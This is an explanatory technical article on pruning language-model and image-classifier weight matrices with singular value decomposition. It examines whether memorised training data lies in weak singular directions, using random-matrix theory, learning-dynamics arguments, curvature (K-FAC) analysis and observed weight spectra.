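# Pruning neural network weights with singular value decomposition, and what it shows about memorisation

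## Singular values, low-rank approximation and two meanings of memorisation

Singular value decomposition (SVD) expresses any matrix, a rectangular table of numbers, as a sum of simple pieces ranked by strength. Neural networks store almost everything they learn in matrices, so a researcher can decompose one of a trained network's matrices, delete the weakest pieces and see how the network's behaviour changes. Engineers mostly do this to make models smaller. Researchers have also found that it sometimes improves a language model's answers and can stop a model from reciting passages of its training text. That last finding suggests that memorised data lies in the weak pieces and general ability in the strong ones. This idea is hard to test, partly because studies differ in how they report the amount they delete and in what they count as memorisation.

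Pruning a network usually means setting individual weights to zero, or removing whole rows or columns of a weight matrix. Pruning with SVD instead removes a pattern that spreads across the entire matrix, which changes nearly every weight a little.

### Weight matrices in a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part, as Ntovas, Doumanoglou and colleagues explain in *Compressing What Matters* (2026). Most of the computation in both parts consists of multiplying vectors by weight matrices. Training adjusts the entries of these matrices.

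Attention moves information between positions in the text. Three matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. How closely one token's query matches another token's key determines how much of the second token's value flows to the first. A fourth matrix maps the result back into the model's main stream of vectors.

The feed-forward part, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), then works on each position separately. An "up" projection expands the vector, a simple nonlinear function acts on the result, and a "down" projection shrinks it back to its original size. Many newer models add a "gate" projection, whose output multiplies the output of the up projection entry by entry. Most of the memorisation experiments edit these MLP matrices.

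To check whether an edit has damaged a model, researchers usually report perplexity. The model reads a text and, at each position, assigns a probability to the token that comes next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. A model that always gave the true next token a probability of one in twenty would have a perplexity of 20, and lower is better. Training minimises the logarithm of perplexity, so perplexity is a natural test of general fluency. Because it is an average over all kinds of text, it may change little when a model loses a narrow skill.

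### The decomposition and truncation

The SVD of a matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns is

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{\min(m,n)} \sigma_i \, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0.$$

Each term combines an input direction $v_i$, an output direction $u_i$ and a strength $\sigma_i$, the singular value. All the directions have length one, and the input directions are at right angles to one another, as are the output directions. Multiplying a vector $x$ by $W$ takes the component of $x$ along each $v_i$, scales it by $\sigma_i$, and adds that amount of $u_i$ to the output. Terms with large singular values are the strong directions of the matrix, and terms with small ones are the weak directions. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, call the weak ones "higher-order components", which can mislead a reader who takes "higher" to mean larger.

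Truncation sets the smallest singular values to zero and keeps the rest. The rank of a matrix is its number of nonzero singular values, so keeping only the top $r$ gives a matrix of rank at most $r$. By the Eckart-Young theorem (Eckart-Young-Mirsky in its general form), no other matrix of rank $r$ or less is closer to the original, whether the difference is measured in the spectral norm or the Frobenius norm. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch any input, and the truncation error in this norm is the largest singular value dropped. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and the error in this norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values dropped.

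If a matrix has singular values 10, 5 and 1, dropping the last one leaves an error of 1 in both the spectral and Frobenius norms, and no rank-two matrix has a smaller error in either norm. Dropping the last two leaves a spectral error of 5 and a Frobenius error of about 5.1.

### Stating how much is kept

Removing the singular value 1 from that small matrix leaves two of its three directions, or 67%. The sum of the singular values falls from 16 to 15, leaving 93.75%, and the sum of their squares falls from 126 to 125, leaving 99.2%. When the strongest directions are kept, the percentage of directions left is never higher than the percentage of the sum left, which is never higher than the percentage of the sum of squares left. The three percentages are equal only if all the singular values are equal.

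Papers use all of these measures and some others. Sharma and colleagues report the fraction of the maximum rank that they preserve. *Decomposed Trust* (Asante, Chowdhury and Li, 2025) reports the share of the plain sum of singular values, with settings such as 70%, 50% and 30%. Work on compression tends to count parameters. In *SVD-LLM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the "compression ratio" is the percentage of parameters removed. "Energy" commonly refers to squared singular values, but *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) uses it differently. The 60% "energy retained" reported for its main method is a share of estimated curvature, which is how sharply the model's loss rises when the weights move in a given direction.

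Keeping half of a matrix can mean anything from a mild edit to deleting nearly all of it, depending on what is measured. Suppose a 100 by 100 matrix has one singular value of 100 and ninety-nine of 5. Keeping 50% of the directions means keeping 50 of them. Keeping 50% of the sum of the singular values takes 41. If two smaller matrices replace the original, keeping 50% of the parameters leaves room for 25. Keeping 50% of the sum of the squared singular values takes only one, because the first direction accounts for 80% of that sum.

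Effective rank describes the spectrum itself and needs no cut-off. Divide each singular value by the sum of them all, so that the results $p_i$ add up to one like probabilities, and compute

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

The expression in brackets is the Shannon entropy of the distribution. If one singular value dominates completely, the entropy is near zero and the effective rank is near 1. If all the nonzero singular values are equal, the effective rank equals the ordinary rank. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) describes effective rank as interpolating smoothly between these extremes. For singular values of 10, 5 and 1, the effective rank is 2.29.

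Other papers use the same name for different formulas. *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights* (Yunis, Patel and colleagues, 2024) uses the entropy without the exponential, and divides it by the full rank to compare layers. *Layer-wise dynamic rank for compressing large language models* (2025) keeps the exponential but starts from squared singular values, taken from a rescaled weight matrix. A separate measure, stable rank, divides the sum of the squared singular values by the square of the largest. The table applies each formula to the two example matrices, without the rescaling.

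| Measure | Values 10, 5, 1 | One value of 100, ninety-nine of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, from plain singular values | 2.29 | 71.9 |
| Effective rank, from squared singular values | 1.72 | 4.1 |
| Entropy alone (Yunis and colleagues) | 0.83 | 4.28 |
| Entropy divided by full rank (Yunis and colleagues) | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Stable rank | 1.26 | 1.25 |

The right-hand column shows why *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) prefers effective rank to stable rank for predicting how far a matrix will compress. A single dominant singular value can hold stable rank near one while many other directions remain active. The squared version of effective rank has much the same weakness, so a low figure means little unless the reader knows which formula produced it.

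None of these measures shows where signal ends and noise begins. Random-matrix theory offers one possible way to separate them using the Marchenko-Pastur bulk, which is the range of singular values that a purely random matrix of the same shape would have.

### When truncation saves space

Truncation alone does not reduce storage, because setting singular values to zero and multiplying the factors back together gives a matrix of the same shape, with just as many numbers to store. Many memorisation researchers do this because they are interested in how the edited model behaves, not in its size.

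A saving requires storing the truncated matrix as two thin factors, one of $m$ by $r$ and one of $r$ by $n$, with the singular values folded into them. The factors hold $r(m+n)$ numbers where the original held $mn$, so they take less space only if

$$r < \frac{mn}{m+n}.$$

For a square matrix, the threshold is half the full rank. In an example from *Language model compression with weighted low-rank factorization* (2022), keeping the top 30% of a square matrix's singular values removes about 40% of its parameters.

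MLP matrices are not square. In Llama-2 7B, an open model used in many of these studies, they measure 4,096 by 11,008. The full rank is 4,096 and the threshold is 2,985, so the first 1,111 deletions save no storage. Deleting only the weakest 1% of directions and storing the rest as two factors takes about 61 million numbers, compared with 45 million for the original matrix.

Safari and Hutter (2026), in *SVD-Surgeon*, rearrange the formula to show that removing a share $\rho$ of the parameters means keeping $r = (1-\rho)\,mn/(m+n)$ directions. Halving the storage of the Llama matrix means keeping 1,493 directions, about 36% of them. Even a 20% reduction deletes about 42% of the directions. Compression therefore removes a much larger share of the directions than of the parameters, so it would be a mistake to compare compression ratios directly with the percentages in memorisation experiments.

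The threshold comes from storing the matrix as two factors, not from low rank itself. Two thin factors contain redundancy because the singular directions must be at right angles to one another, so their entries can't all vary freely. *Pivoting Factorization* (Zhao, Zhang and Cannistraci, 2025) exploits this by storing $r$ linearly independent rows of the truncated matrix in full, and every other row as the coefficients that combine them. This takes $r(m+n) - r^2 + r$ numbers and reproduces the truncated matrix without further error. Apart from the $r$ numbers that record row positions, it saves space at any rank below the maximum. At half the original storage, the Llama matrix would keep about 41% of its directions in this format, instead of 36% with two factors. Most of the compression literature still uses two plain factors.

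### A weak direction can have a large effect

The Eckart-Young theorem is about the error in the weights, but a network's performance depends on the error in the outputs. The output error depends on both the weight error and the inputs to the matrix.

Suppose a matrix has two directions, with singular values 3 and 1, and typical inputs have a component of size 0.1 along the first input direction and 2 along the second. The first direction then contributes 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 to the output, and the second contributes 1 × 2 = 2. Truncation drops the second direction because its singular value is smaller, which removes almost all of the output. Dropping the first direction instead would have changed the output by only 0.3. The theorem still holds, since dropping the second direction does leave the closest rank-one matrix. Closeness of matrices would be the right criterion if inputs were spread evenly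 over all directions, but the vectors inside a trained network are not.

Wang and colleagues make the same point about a compression method that first rescales the weights by the average size of each input channel. In their example, cutting a singular value of 0.1 raises the output error by 1.1, while cutting one of 0.9 raises it by 0.7. To fix this, they use a form of activation-aware factorisation, which adjusts the matrix for the statistics of real inputs before decomposing it.

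A further gap lies between a matrix's output and the model's final predictions, since later layers may amplify a change or ignore it. Safari and Hutter estimate the rise in the model's loss when one singular value $\sigma_i$ goes to zero and the others shift to compensate as well as they can:

$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\sigma_i^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{ii}}.$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the singular values. If $H$ were the identity matrix, the loss would be equally sensitive to every singular value and no two of them would interact. The formula would then reduce to $\sigma_i^2/2$, and truncating the smallest values would be the best choice. Safari and Hutter write that truncating the smallest values is "rarely optimal" in practice.

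So a "weak" direction is one with a small singular value, which does not tell us how much the model relies on it. Truncation may still work well as a rough guide if a trained matrix's strong directions line up with the directions in which its inputs are largest. Merullo and colleagues suggest that this alignment explains why plain SVD does well in some of their experiments, though they did not measure it directly. A weak direction could matter a great deal to one recited passage, whose internal vectors happen to point along it, and hardly at all to ordinary text, or it could carry something that every sentence needs.

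### Verbatim recall and label memorisation

Researchers use "memorisation" for at least two things, and the evidence about weak directions comes from both.

Verbatim recall is a language model's ability to continue a passage from its training data token for token. To test for it, an experimenter gives the model the opening of a training passage, lets it continue by greedy decoding (always choosing the most probable next token), and compares the continuation with the real one. Merullo and colleagues describe openings of 64 tokens and continuations of 48, though one passage of their paper gives the two lengths the other way round. Their strict score counts only exact matches. Their loose score also allows edits (inserted, deleted or substituted tokens) up to a quarter of the length, which is 12 edits in 48 tokens. They also report the average number of edits relative to length. Near-match scores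 are useful because a model that changes one word in a copyrighted paragraph has not forgotten the paragraph.

The passages in such a test are usually ones that the unedited model already recites, so its score starts close to 100%. If an edit lowers the score to 5%, the model still recites 5% of those hand-picked passages. The score doesn't measure what share of the whole training corpus the model could recite before or after the edit.

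Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, instead measure the length of the longest correct continuation a model gives when prompted with every stretch of 8, 16, 32 and 64 tokens from a passage, leaving out prompts that give the answer away. They also show that an exact match does not always mean that the model stored the text, since some matches come from ordinary prediction. They examined sequences that Pythia 6.9B, an open research model, seemed to have memorised despite their rarity in the training data. Of these, 54% were templates whose variable parts were usually in the prompt, and another 17% followed a pattern such as an ordered run of numbers. Some of the rest were variants of texts that were more common than string matching had suggested. In other cases, a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the sequence could already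 produce it.

Label memorisation applies mainly to classifiers, networks that assign each input to a category. The experimenter gives some training examples random labels, so a picture of a dog may be labelled "teapot". No general rule could predict such a label, so a network that learns it must have memorised that example. Yunis and colleagues compare networks trained on random labels with networks trained on true ones. Merullo and colleagues instead falsify the labels of a tenth of the training images for an image classifier. They then track how often the network still gives the false label, how often it gives the true label for the same image, and how accurate it is on new images. Tests of recited text have no equivalent of the second measure. If an edit removes a false label and the true one appears in its place, the network must already have had some general knowledge of the image.

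This makes label memorisation the cleaner experiment, because the experimenter knows exactly what the network had to memorise and general ability cannot help with it. By contrast, Huang and colleagues point out that the texts language models memorise are neither noisy nor especially unusual, and their experiments suggest that models rebuild such texts partly with general language skills. They continued training Pythia models with new passages mixed in, along with copies of those passages whose tokens they had shuffled, which are the closest thing in text to random labels. In one test, the 6.9B model was trained on each passage once, in a batch of 128 sequences (a batch is the group of examples used for a single update of the weights). Its recall of the originals peaked at an average of about 12 tokens in a row, compared with about 5 for the shuffled copies. Recall of the originals got shorter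 with larger batches, while recall of the shuffled copies did not change. When passages were repeated, the models again memorised the originals better in all but one of the comparisons. If recalling real prose relies on the same directions as ordinary language use, then finding false labels in the weak directions of an image classifier would not show that a language model stores memorised paragraphs in its own weak directions.

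## Three theoretical arguments about where memorised data should lie

There are three theoretical reasons to expect memorised data and general knowledge to occupy different directions of a weight matrix. The first is based on the matrix's random initial values, the second on how fast each direction grows, and the third on how sharply the loss changes when the weights change. They do not all place memorised data in the same directions, and none describes a real transformer exactly.

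### Learned structure plus random noise

A weight matrix starts out as random numbers, and training does not erase all of that randomness. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022), in *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*, therefore model a trained matrix as a sum:

$$W = W_0 + W_{\text{noise}}.$$

The matrix $W_0$ has low rank and holds what the network has learned. The entries of $W_{\text{noise}}$ are independent random numbers with mean zero. If the model is right, any singular values that pure noise would not produce can be attributed to learning.

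Suppose the noise matrix has $n$ rows and $m$ columns, with $n \ge m$, and call $q = m/n$ its aspect ratio. If each entry has variance $\sigma^2/n$ and the matrix is large, its singular values follow the Marchenko-Pastur law. Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025), in *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, give the density as

$$p(x) = \frac{\sqrt{(x^2 - x_{\min}^2)(x_{\max}^2 - x^2)}}{\pi q \sigma^2 x}, \qquad x_{\min} = \sigma(1-\sqrt{q}), \quad x_{\max} = \sigma(1+\sqrt{q}),$$

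with nothing outside the two edges. For $q = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1$, the edges are 0.29 and 1.71. The strongest direction is almost six times as strong as the weakest, although the matrix contains only noise. A spread of singular values is therefore no sign of learning by itself.

Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, worked out what happens when someone plants a direction of strength $\theta$ in such a matrix. With $\sigma = 1$, the observed singular value is

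$$\gamma = \sqrt{\frac{(1+\theta^2)(q+\theta^2)}{\theta^2}} \quad \text{if } \theta > q^{1/4}.$$

At or below the threshold $q^{1/4}$, the planted direction produces no singular value outside the bulk. The table gives some values for $q = 0.5$, where the threshold is about 0.84. The last two columns show the squared cosine of the angle between the observed and planted directions, so 1 is a perfect match.

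| Planted strength | Observed singular value | Match of input direction | Match of output direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | none above 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.73 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1.41 | 1.94 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 3.00 | 3.25 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

Multiplying out the formula gives $\gamma^2 = \theta^2 + 1 + q + q/\theta^2$, so noise always makes a visible direction look stronger than it is. Noise also tilts the direction, so even a singular value clearly outside the bulk belongs to a mixture of signal and noise. These results are limits for infinitely large matrices, but they hold approximately at modest sizes. When Nishikawa and colleagues planted signals of strength 3 and 2 in 100 by 200 random matrices, the average matches were within about 0.001 of the predictions.

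A planted direction of strength 0.5 is still in the matrix, but it has no singular value of its own because the decomposition spreads it over many directions of the bulk. Truncating the whole bulk would delete it along with the noise.

Recovering the planted strength from the observed one means solving the formula for $\theta$, which is a quadratic equation in $\theta^2$. For general $\sigma$, the solution is

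$$\theta = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\left(\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\right)^2 - q - 1 + \sqrt{\left(\left(\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\right)^2 - q - 1\right)^2 - 4q}}.$$

The formula correctly takes an observed singular value of 1.94 back to 1.41. In their 2022 preprint, Staats and colleagues omit the $\sqrt{2}$, which comes from the factor of one half that the quadratic formula puts inside the outer root. Their version turns 1.94 into 2.00, although the correction is meant to shrink the value. Nishikawa and colleagues include the factor. The error is probably only in the printed equation, since the preprint describes very large singular values as moving only a little, whereas the equation as printed would raise them by about 41%.

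If the bulk is left over from initialisation, as the noise model assumes, the weakest directions hold neither rules nor memorised data. A rule that many examples share should produce a few large singular values. Arbitrary labels change the weights in many unrelated ways, so they should take up more directions, each with less strength. Staats and colleagues deleted directions one after another and concluded that wrong labels are stored in intermediate singular values, which fits this argument.

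However, weights that look random can still hold information. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, give the example of a "student" network trained to copy a "teacher" whose weights are random. A perfect student of the same design would pass every test of randomness, yet its weights would contain everything the task requires. Memorised items could also look random, because each may add only a small rank-one piece to the matrix, and the sum of many unrelated pieces is itself close to a random matrix. Staats and colleagues report that the intermediate directions that matter for wrong labels do have random-looking singular vectors.

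It is also not settled whether a single bulk of independent noise describes trained networks well. The noise level $\sigma$ has to be estimated by fitting, and in one layer with 1,024 singular values, the two fitting methods that Nishikawa and colleagues compare put 226 and 260 of them above the edge. *Weight matrices compression based on PDB model in deep neural networks* replaces the single bulk with a more general model that has two. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) found that the spectra of pretrained transformers depart from random-matrix predictions at the small end as well as the large end. They interpret such departures as evidence of learning, which would mean that some of the weakest directions are not noise.

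### Strong directions grow faster

The noise model takes the trained matrix as given. A separate line of theory is about how the matrix's strong directions became strong. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied deep linear networks, which multiply their input by one matrix after another with no nonlinear function in between. Such a network can compute only what a single matrix could, but it learns differently because the gradient for each layer depends on the weights of the others.

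They assumed that the input features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. In that case, all the network can learn is in a single matrix, the sum over the training examples of each desired output times its transposed input. The SVD of this matrix splits the task into separate associations, each with a strength $s$. In a network with two weight matrices, the strength $u$ that the network has given to an association so far obeys

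$$\tau \frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s-u),$$

where $\tau$ is the inverse of the learning rate. Growth is slow while $u$ is small, speeds up as $u$ grows, and stops when $u$ reaches $s$. Learning an association takes a time roughly proportional to $1/s$.

Suppose 100 training examples have inputs at right angles to one another and the same target output, while one more example has an unrelated target output. If every input and output has length one, the shared association has strength $\sqrt{100} = 10$ and the single example's association has strength 1. If both start at 0.001, the network is halfway to learning the shared association at time 0.46 and the single example's at time 3.45, in units of $\tau$. At time 0.92, when the shared association is almost fully learned, the single example's has only reached 0.006. The network eventually learns it too, but as a direction a tenth as strong.

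More layers widen the gap. Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, proved that in a product of $N$ matrices the singular values change at the rate

$$\frac{d\sigma_r}{dt} = -N\,\sigma_r^{\,2-2/N}\,\big\langle \nabla \ell(W),\, u_r v_r^{\top}\big\rangle.$$

The bracket measures how strongly the loss pulls on direction $r$. If two directions have strengths 1 and 0.1 and the pull on them is equal, they grow at the same speed in a single matrix. With two layers the stronger one grows 10 times as fast as the weaker, with three about 22 times, and with very many layers close to 100 times. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) describes the result as a kind of momentum. The singular values start near zero and rise one after another, each growing quickly once it passes a critical size.

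Arora and colleagues also trained products of matrices to fill in a 100 by 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,000 of its 10,000 entries. As predicted, extra depth made small singular values move more slowly and large ones faster, and the solutions had lower effective rank. When they supplied few entries, products of three or four matrices recovered the missing ones much more accurately than products of two.

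Under this theory, memorised data should lie in the weak directions, because structure that many examples share becomes strong early, while whatever is peculiar to one example is learned late and stays weak. But the derivation assumes that the layers are aligned, meaning that the output directions of each layer are the input directions of the next, so that each association passes through the network without mixing with the others. Arora and colleagues derive this alignment from a balance condition at the start of training, $W_{j+1}^{\top}W_{j+1} = W_j W_j^{\top}$, which nearly holds if all weights begin close to zero. Networks in practical use begin with larger random weights. The noise model depends on that randomness, so the two arguments make nearly opposite assumptions about initialisation. How closely the layers of real networks align has to be measured.

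The theory also doesn't cover nonlinear functions. Saxe and colleagues trained a small nonlinear network on one of their tasks and saw similar learning curves, but they caution that the resemblance is "likely to be problem dependent". A further limitation is that the theory describes the product of all the layers, whereas truncation acts on one matrix at a time. In a balanced two-layer network, each layer has the square root of the total strength, so a ratio of 10 to 1 in the product is only about 3.2 to 1 in either matrix.

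More basically, the equations contain no term for memorisation. They rank associations by how strongly the data supports them. A network would learn a real rule of grammar late and only weakly if the rule appeared in just a handful of documents. It could memorise a software licence early if the text appeared thousands of times in the training data, because each appearance affects the weights.

### Weight decay and the noise of training

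Most networks also train with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. For plain gradient descent, this is the same as adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. In a single matrix, that sum equals the sum of the squared singular values, so weight decay pulls each singular value towards zero in proportion to its size. Because the pull weakens as the value shrinks, a direction that is even slightly useful keeps a smaller but nonzero singular value.

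Weight decay acts differently on a product of layers. If two balanced layers share a direction whose total strength is $\sigma$, each layer has a singular value of $\sqrt{\sigma}$ and the squared weights add up to $2\sigma$. The pull towards zero no longer depends on $\sigma$, so weight decay removes a direction entirely if its benefit is too small to offset the pull. With three layers, the squared weights add up to $3\sigma^{2/3}$, and the pull grows as the direction weakens. Weight decay therefore removes weak directions of the product and keeps strong ones, which is why it favours low rank.

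A direction that helps with only one example in a million lowers the average loss by a millionth of the amount it lowers the loss on that example, but weight decay penalises it as much as any other direction of the same strength. One would expect weight decay to remove such directions first, or to force memorised items into directions that they share with other things.

There is a more direct link between the weights and the training text. When training with weight decay settles down, the decay exactly offsets the average gradient, so that

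$$W = -\frac{1}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\big[g a^{\top}\big].$$

Here $c$ sets the amount of weight decay, $a$ is the vector that enters the matrix at a given token, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss at the matrix's output. The matrix is then a sum of rank-one pieces, one for each token of training text. Pieces that resemble one another add up to strong directions, while a piece unlike any other stays small. This supports the idea that memorised items lie in weak directions. But $g$ is close to zero for tokens that the model already predicts well, so an item that the model can barely fit contributes more than an easy one.

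Real training is also noisy, because stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates each gradient from a small random batch. Olsen, Fatehmanesh and colleagues (2025), in *From SGD to Spectra*, derive an equation for how singular values move under such noise. Besides the pull of the loss and random kicks from the batches, it contains a repulsion between singular values,

$$\sum_{j \ne k} \frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_k^2 - \sigma_j^2},$$

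multiplied by the learning rate and the noise level. A neighbour at 0.9 pushes a singular value of 1 upwards with a force of 5.3, and a neighbour at 0.5 with a force of only 1.3. A further term pushes values away from zero. In this account, the bulk is more than a remnant of initialisation, since batch noise keeps spreading it out while the gradient pulls a few values beyond its edge.

The derivation assumes that the noise is equally strong in all directions, which Olsen and colleagues acknowledge is an idealisation. They also describe the final distribution of singular values as having power-law tails, which would mean a fair number of very strong directions. But the density they print has no such tails, because it contains a factor of the form $e^{-k\sigma^2}$, which falls faster than any power of $\sigma$. In their comparison, the fitted curve gave far too few singular values in the tail.

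Noise can also lower the rank. Varre et al. (2024), in *SGD vs GD*, show that in a two-layer linear network, plain gradient descent preserves the matrix's initial rank, while SGD with random label noise reduces it, again through repulsion between eigenvalues. This is compatible with the growth argument, in which weak directions stay close to zero without reaching it. The equations are the same for gradients from memorised items and gradients that reflect a rule. They help explain why trained matrices have a bulk and a few strong directions, but not what those directions contain.

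### Curvature for one example and on average

The last argument involves ranking directions by how much the model's predictions depend on them. Near a minimum of the loss, moving the weights a distance $\delta$ along a direction with curvature $h$ raises the loss by about $h\delta^2/2$. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes the curvature fully and has a row and a column for every weight.

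Merullo and colleagues work with the Fisher information matrix instead:

$$F = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log p(y \mid x)\, \nabla \log p(y \mid x)^{\top}\big].$$

The gradients are with respect to the weights, $x$ is a piece of text from the dataset, and $y$ is a next token sampled from the model's own predictions. Because $y$ is sampled this way, $F$ equals the average Hessian of the loss $-\log p(y \mid x)$ and can be computed without knowing the correct next tokens. The curvature that $F$ gives along any direction is an average of squares, so it is never negative.

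The Fisher matrix is still far too large to compute. For one MLP matrix of Llama-2 7B, with about 45 million weights, it would have some two quadrillion entries. K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, makes it manageable. Martens and Grosse introduced the method in 2015 to speed up training. It uses the fact that the gradient for one weight matrix at one token is just $g a^{\top}$, with $a$ and $g$ as before, except that the loss now uses the randomly drawn token. The exact Fisher matrix therefore averages products of $gg^{\top}$ and $aa^{\top}$. K-FAC averages the two factors separately and multiplies afterwards:

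$$F_W \approx G \otimes A = \mathbb{E}\big[gg^{\top}\big] \otimes \mathbb{E}\big[aa^{\top}\big].$$

The symbol $\otimes$ denotes the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. The two factors for the Llama matrix together have about 138 million entries. Each factor has eigenvectors, which are directions that it stretches without turning. An eigenvector $u$ of $G$ and an eigenvector $v$ of $A$ define a rank-one pattern of weights, $uv^{\top}$, whose estimated curvature is the product of their eigenvalues.

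Earlier studies associated memorised examples with high curvature. If a model has memorised an item, a small change to the relevant weights can ruin its recall of that item and sharply increase the loss on it. Merullo and colleagues argue that when curvature is averaged over many examples, memorisation is instead associated with low curvature.

If 100 memorised items each have curvature 50 in a private direction, where the other items have none, then each private direction has an average curvature of 0.5 across the 100 items. A shared direction in which every item has curvature 5 has an average of 5. For a single item, its private direction is therefore ten times as curved as the shared one, but on average it is only a tenth as curved. If the average also includes 9,900 ordinary passages that have curvature 5 in the shared direction and none in the private ones, the average for each private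 direction drops to 0.005, while the shared direction stays at 5.

Moving the weights by 0.2 along one private direction raises the loss on its item by 1, enough to disrupt the recall, but raises the average over the 100 items by only 0.01. The same move along the shared direction raises the loss on every item by 0.1. Deleting flat directions should therefore suppress recitation with little effect on ordinary text. Merullo and colleagues test a K-FAC edit based on this reasoning. Averaging dilutes the private directions, though "largely cancel in the average" is how they put it. Dilution is the better word because Fisher curvature has no negative terms that could cancel positive ones.

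The calculation depends on each item having its own direction. If all 100 items shared one direction, each with curvature 50, the average curvature in that direction would be 50, and memorisation would be at the sharp end of the ranking. This could happen if models rebuild memorised text partly with general language skills, as the experiments by Huang and colleagues suggest.

A direction can also be flat without holding anything memorised. The model may not use it at all, or may use it only for a skill that few texts require. For example, a direction that matters only for chess notation, with a curvature of 50 in one passage out of 100, has an average curvature of 0.5, the same as a direction that holds a memorised paragraph.

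K-FAC also introduces a distortion, because it multiplies the average squared input by the average squared gradient instead of averaging their product. Suppose the squared input and squared gradient along some direction are both 10 at the same 1% of tokens and zero elsewhere. The true average of their product is 1, but K-FAC estimates 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. For a direction where both are 1 at every token, K-FAC correctly estimates 1. The two directions are equally curved on average, yet K-FAC's estimate for the rarely used one is a hundred times lower. This may help K-FAC pick out memorised text, but it means its ranking of directions partly reflects how rarely the model uses them.

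An argument about flat directions applies to weak singular directions only if the two overlap. Deleting a pattern with coefficient $C$ and curvature $h$ raises the loss by roughly $hC^2/2$. Truncation ranks patterns only by coefficient, which is the singular value, and the K-FAC edit ranks them only by curvature. *Hessian Eigenvectors and Principal Component Analysis of Neural Network Weight Matrices* (Haink, 2023), a master's thesis on image-recognition networks, found that the two rankings partly agree. The directions of highest curvature overlapped mostly with the largest singular directions, and the small singular directions overlapped mostly with flat regions. This may not hold in a language model. The two methods also divide the matrix differently, since the Llama matrix has 4,096 singular directions but 45 million K-FAC patterns.

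### What truncation should do under each argument

The three arguments lead to different predictions about what happens when an experimenter deletes singular directions one at a time, starting from the weakest. If the noise model is right, the first deletions should have no effect. Recall of memorised items should fail once the deletions reach the intermediate directions, and general performance should fail later. If the growth argument is right, the associations with the least support in the data should suffer from the beginning, whether or not they are memorised. If the curvature argument is right, truncation should remove memorised data only to the extent that weak directions happen to be flat, and deleting by curvature should remove more of it for the same loss of fluency.

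Even a clean result would not make weak singular directions a reliable sign of memorisation, because weights with different singular values can produce the same outputs. In a gated MLP, multiplying one row of the up projection by ten and dividing the matching column of the down projection by ten leaves every output unchanged, including every passage the model recites. But a direction that was weak in the up projection may now be one of the strongest. The initial weights, the optimiser and weight decay all influence which of these equivalent versions training produces. Whether memorised data ends up in weak directions therefore depends on how the network was trained, and a result from one kind of network may not apply to another.

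## Weight spectra observed during training

Researchers can check these predictions by decomposing weight matrices saved at different points in training. Finding the singular values takes little computation and no data, so some researchers have also hoped to judge a network's quality from its weights alone.

### Judging a network by the shape of its spectrum

Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, examined the eigenvalues of $W^{\top}W$, which are the squares of the singular values, in a range of image-recognition networks. In small or old networks such as LeNet5, most of the eigenvalues lay inside the Marchenko-Pastur bulk and a few stood above it, much as the noise model describes. Larger networks such as AlexNet and Inception looked different. Their spectra were heavy-tailed, with the density of large eigenvalues falling roughly as a power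 law:

$$\rho(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{-\alpha}.$$

Raising a size threshold tenfold leaves 1/100 as many eigenvalues above it when $\alpha = 3$, and 1/10 as many when $\alpha = 2$. No particular size separates signal from noise in such a spectrum, so truncation has no natural cutoff.

Martin and Mahoney sorted the spectra they saw into "5+1 phases", running from random-like spectra through a bulk with a few outliers to heavy tails. The extra phase is rank collapse, in which one or a few huge eigenvalues dominate. They then trained a small version of AlexNet with batch sizes from 500 images down to 2. With smaller batches, the spectra of its fully connected layers moved from random-like to heavy-tailed, and accuracy on new images rose. An extreme penalty on the size of the weights produced rank collapse.

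If heavy tails accompany good generalisation, the exponent $\alpha$ might rank models without test data. *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) fits power laws to nearly 10,000 matrices from more than 50 pretrained architectures. The exponent lay between 2 and 4 for 70–80% of the matrices and below 2 for another 10–20%. The paper associates smaller exponents with better generalisation. *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (2022) applies the approach to language models. It also notes that other distributions, such as the lognormal, can look straight on a log-log plot, so an apparently good fit does not establish a power law.

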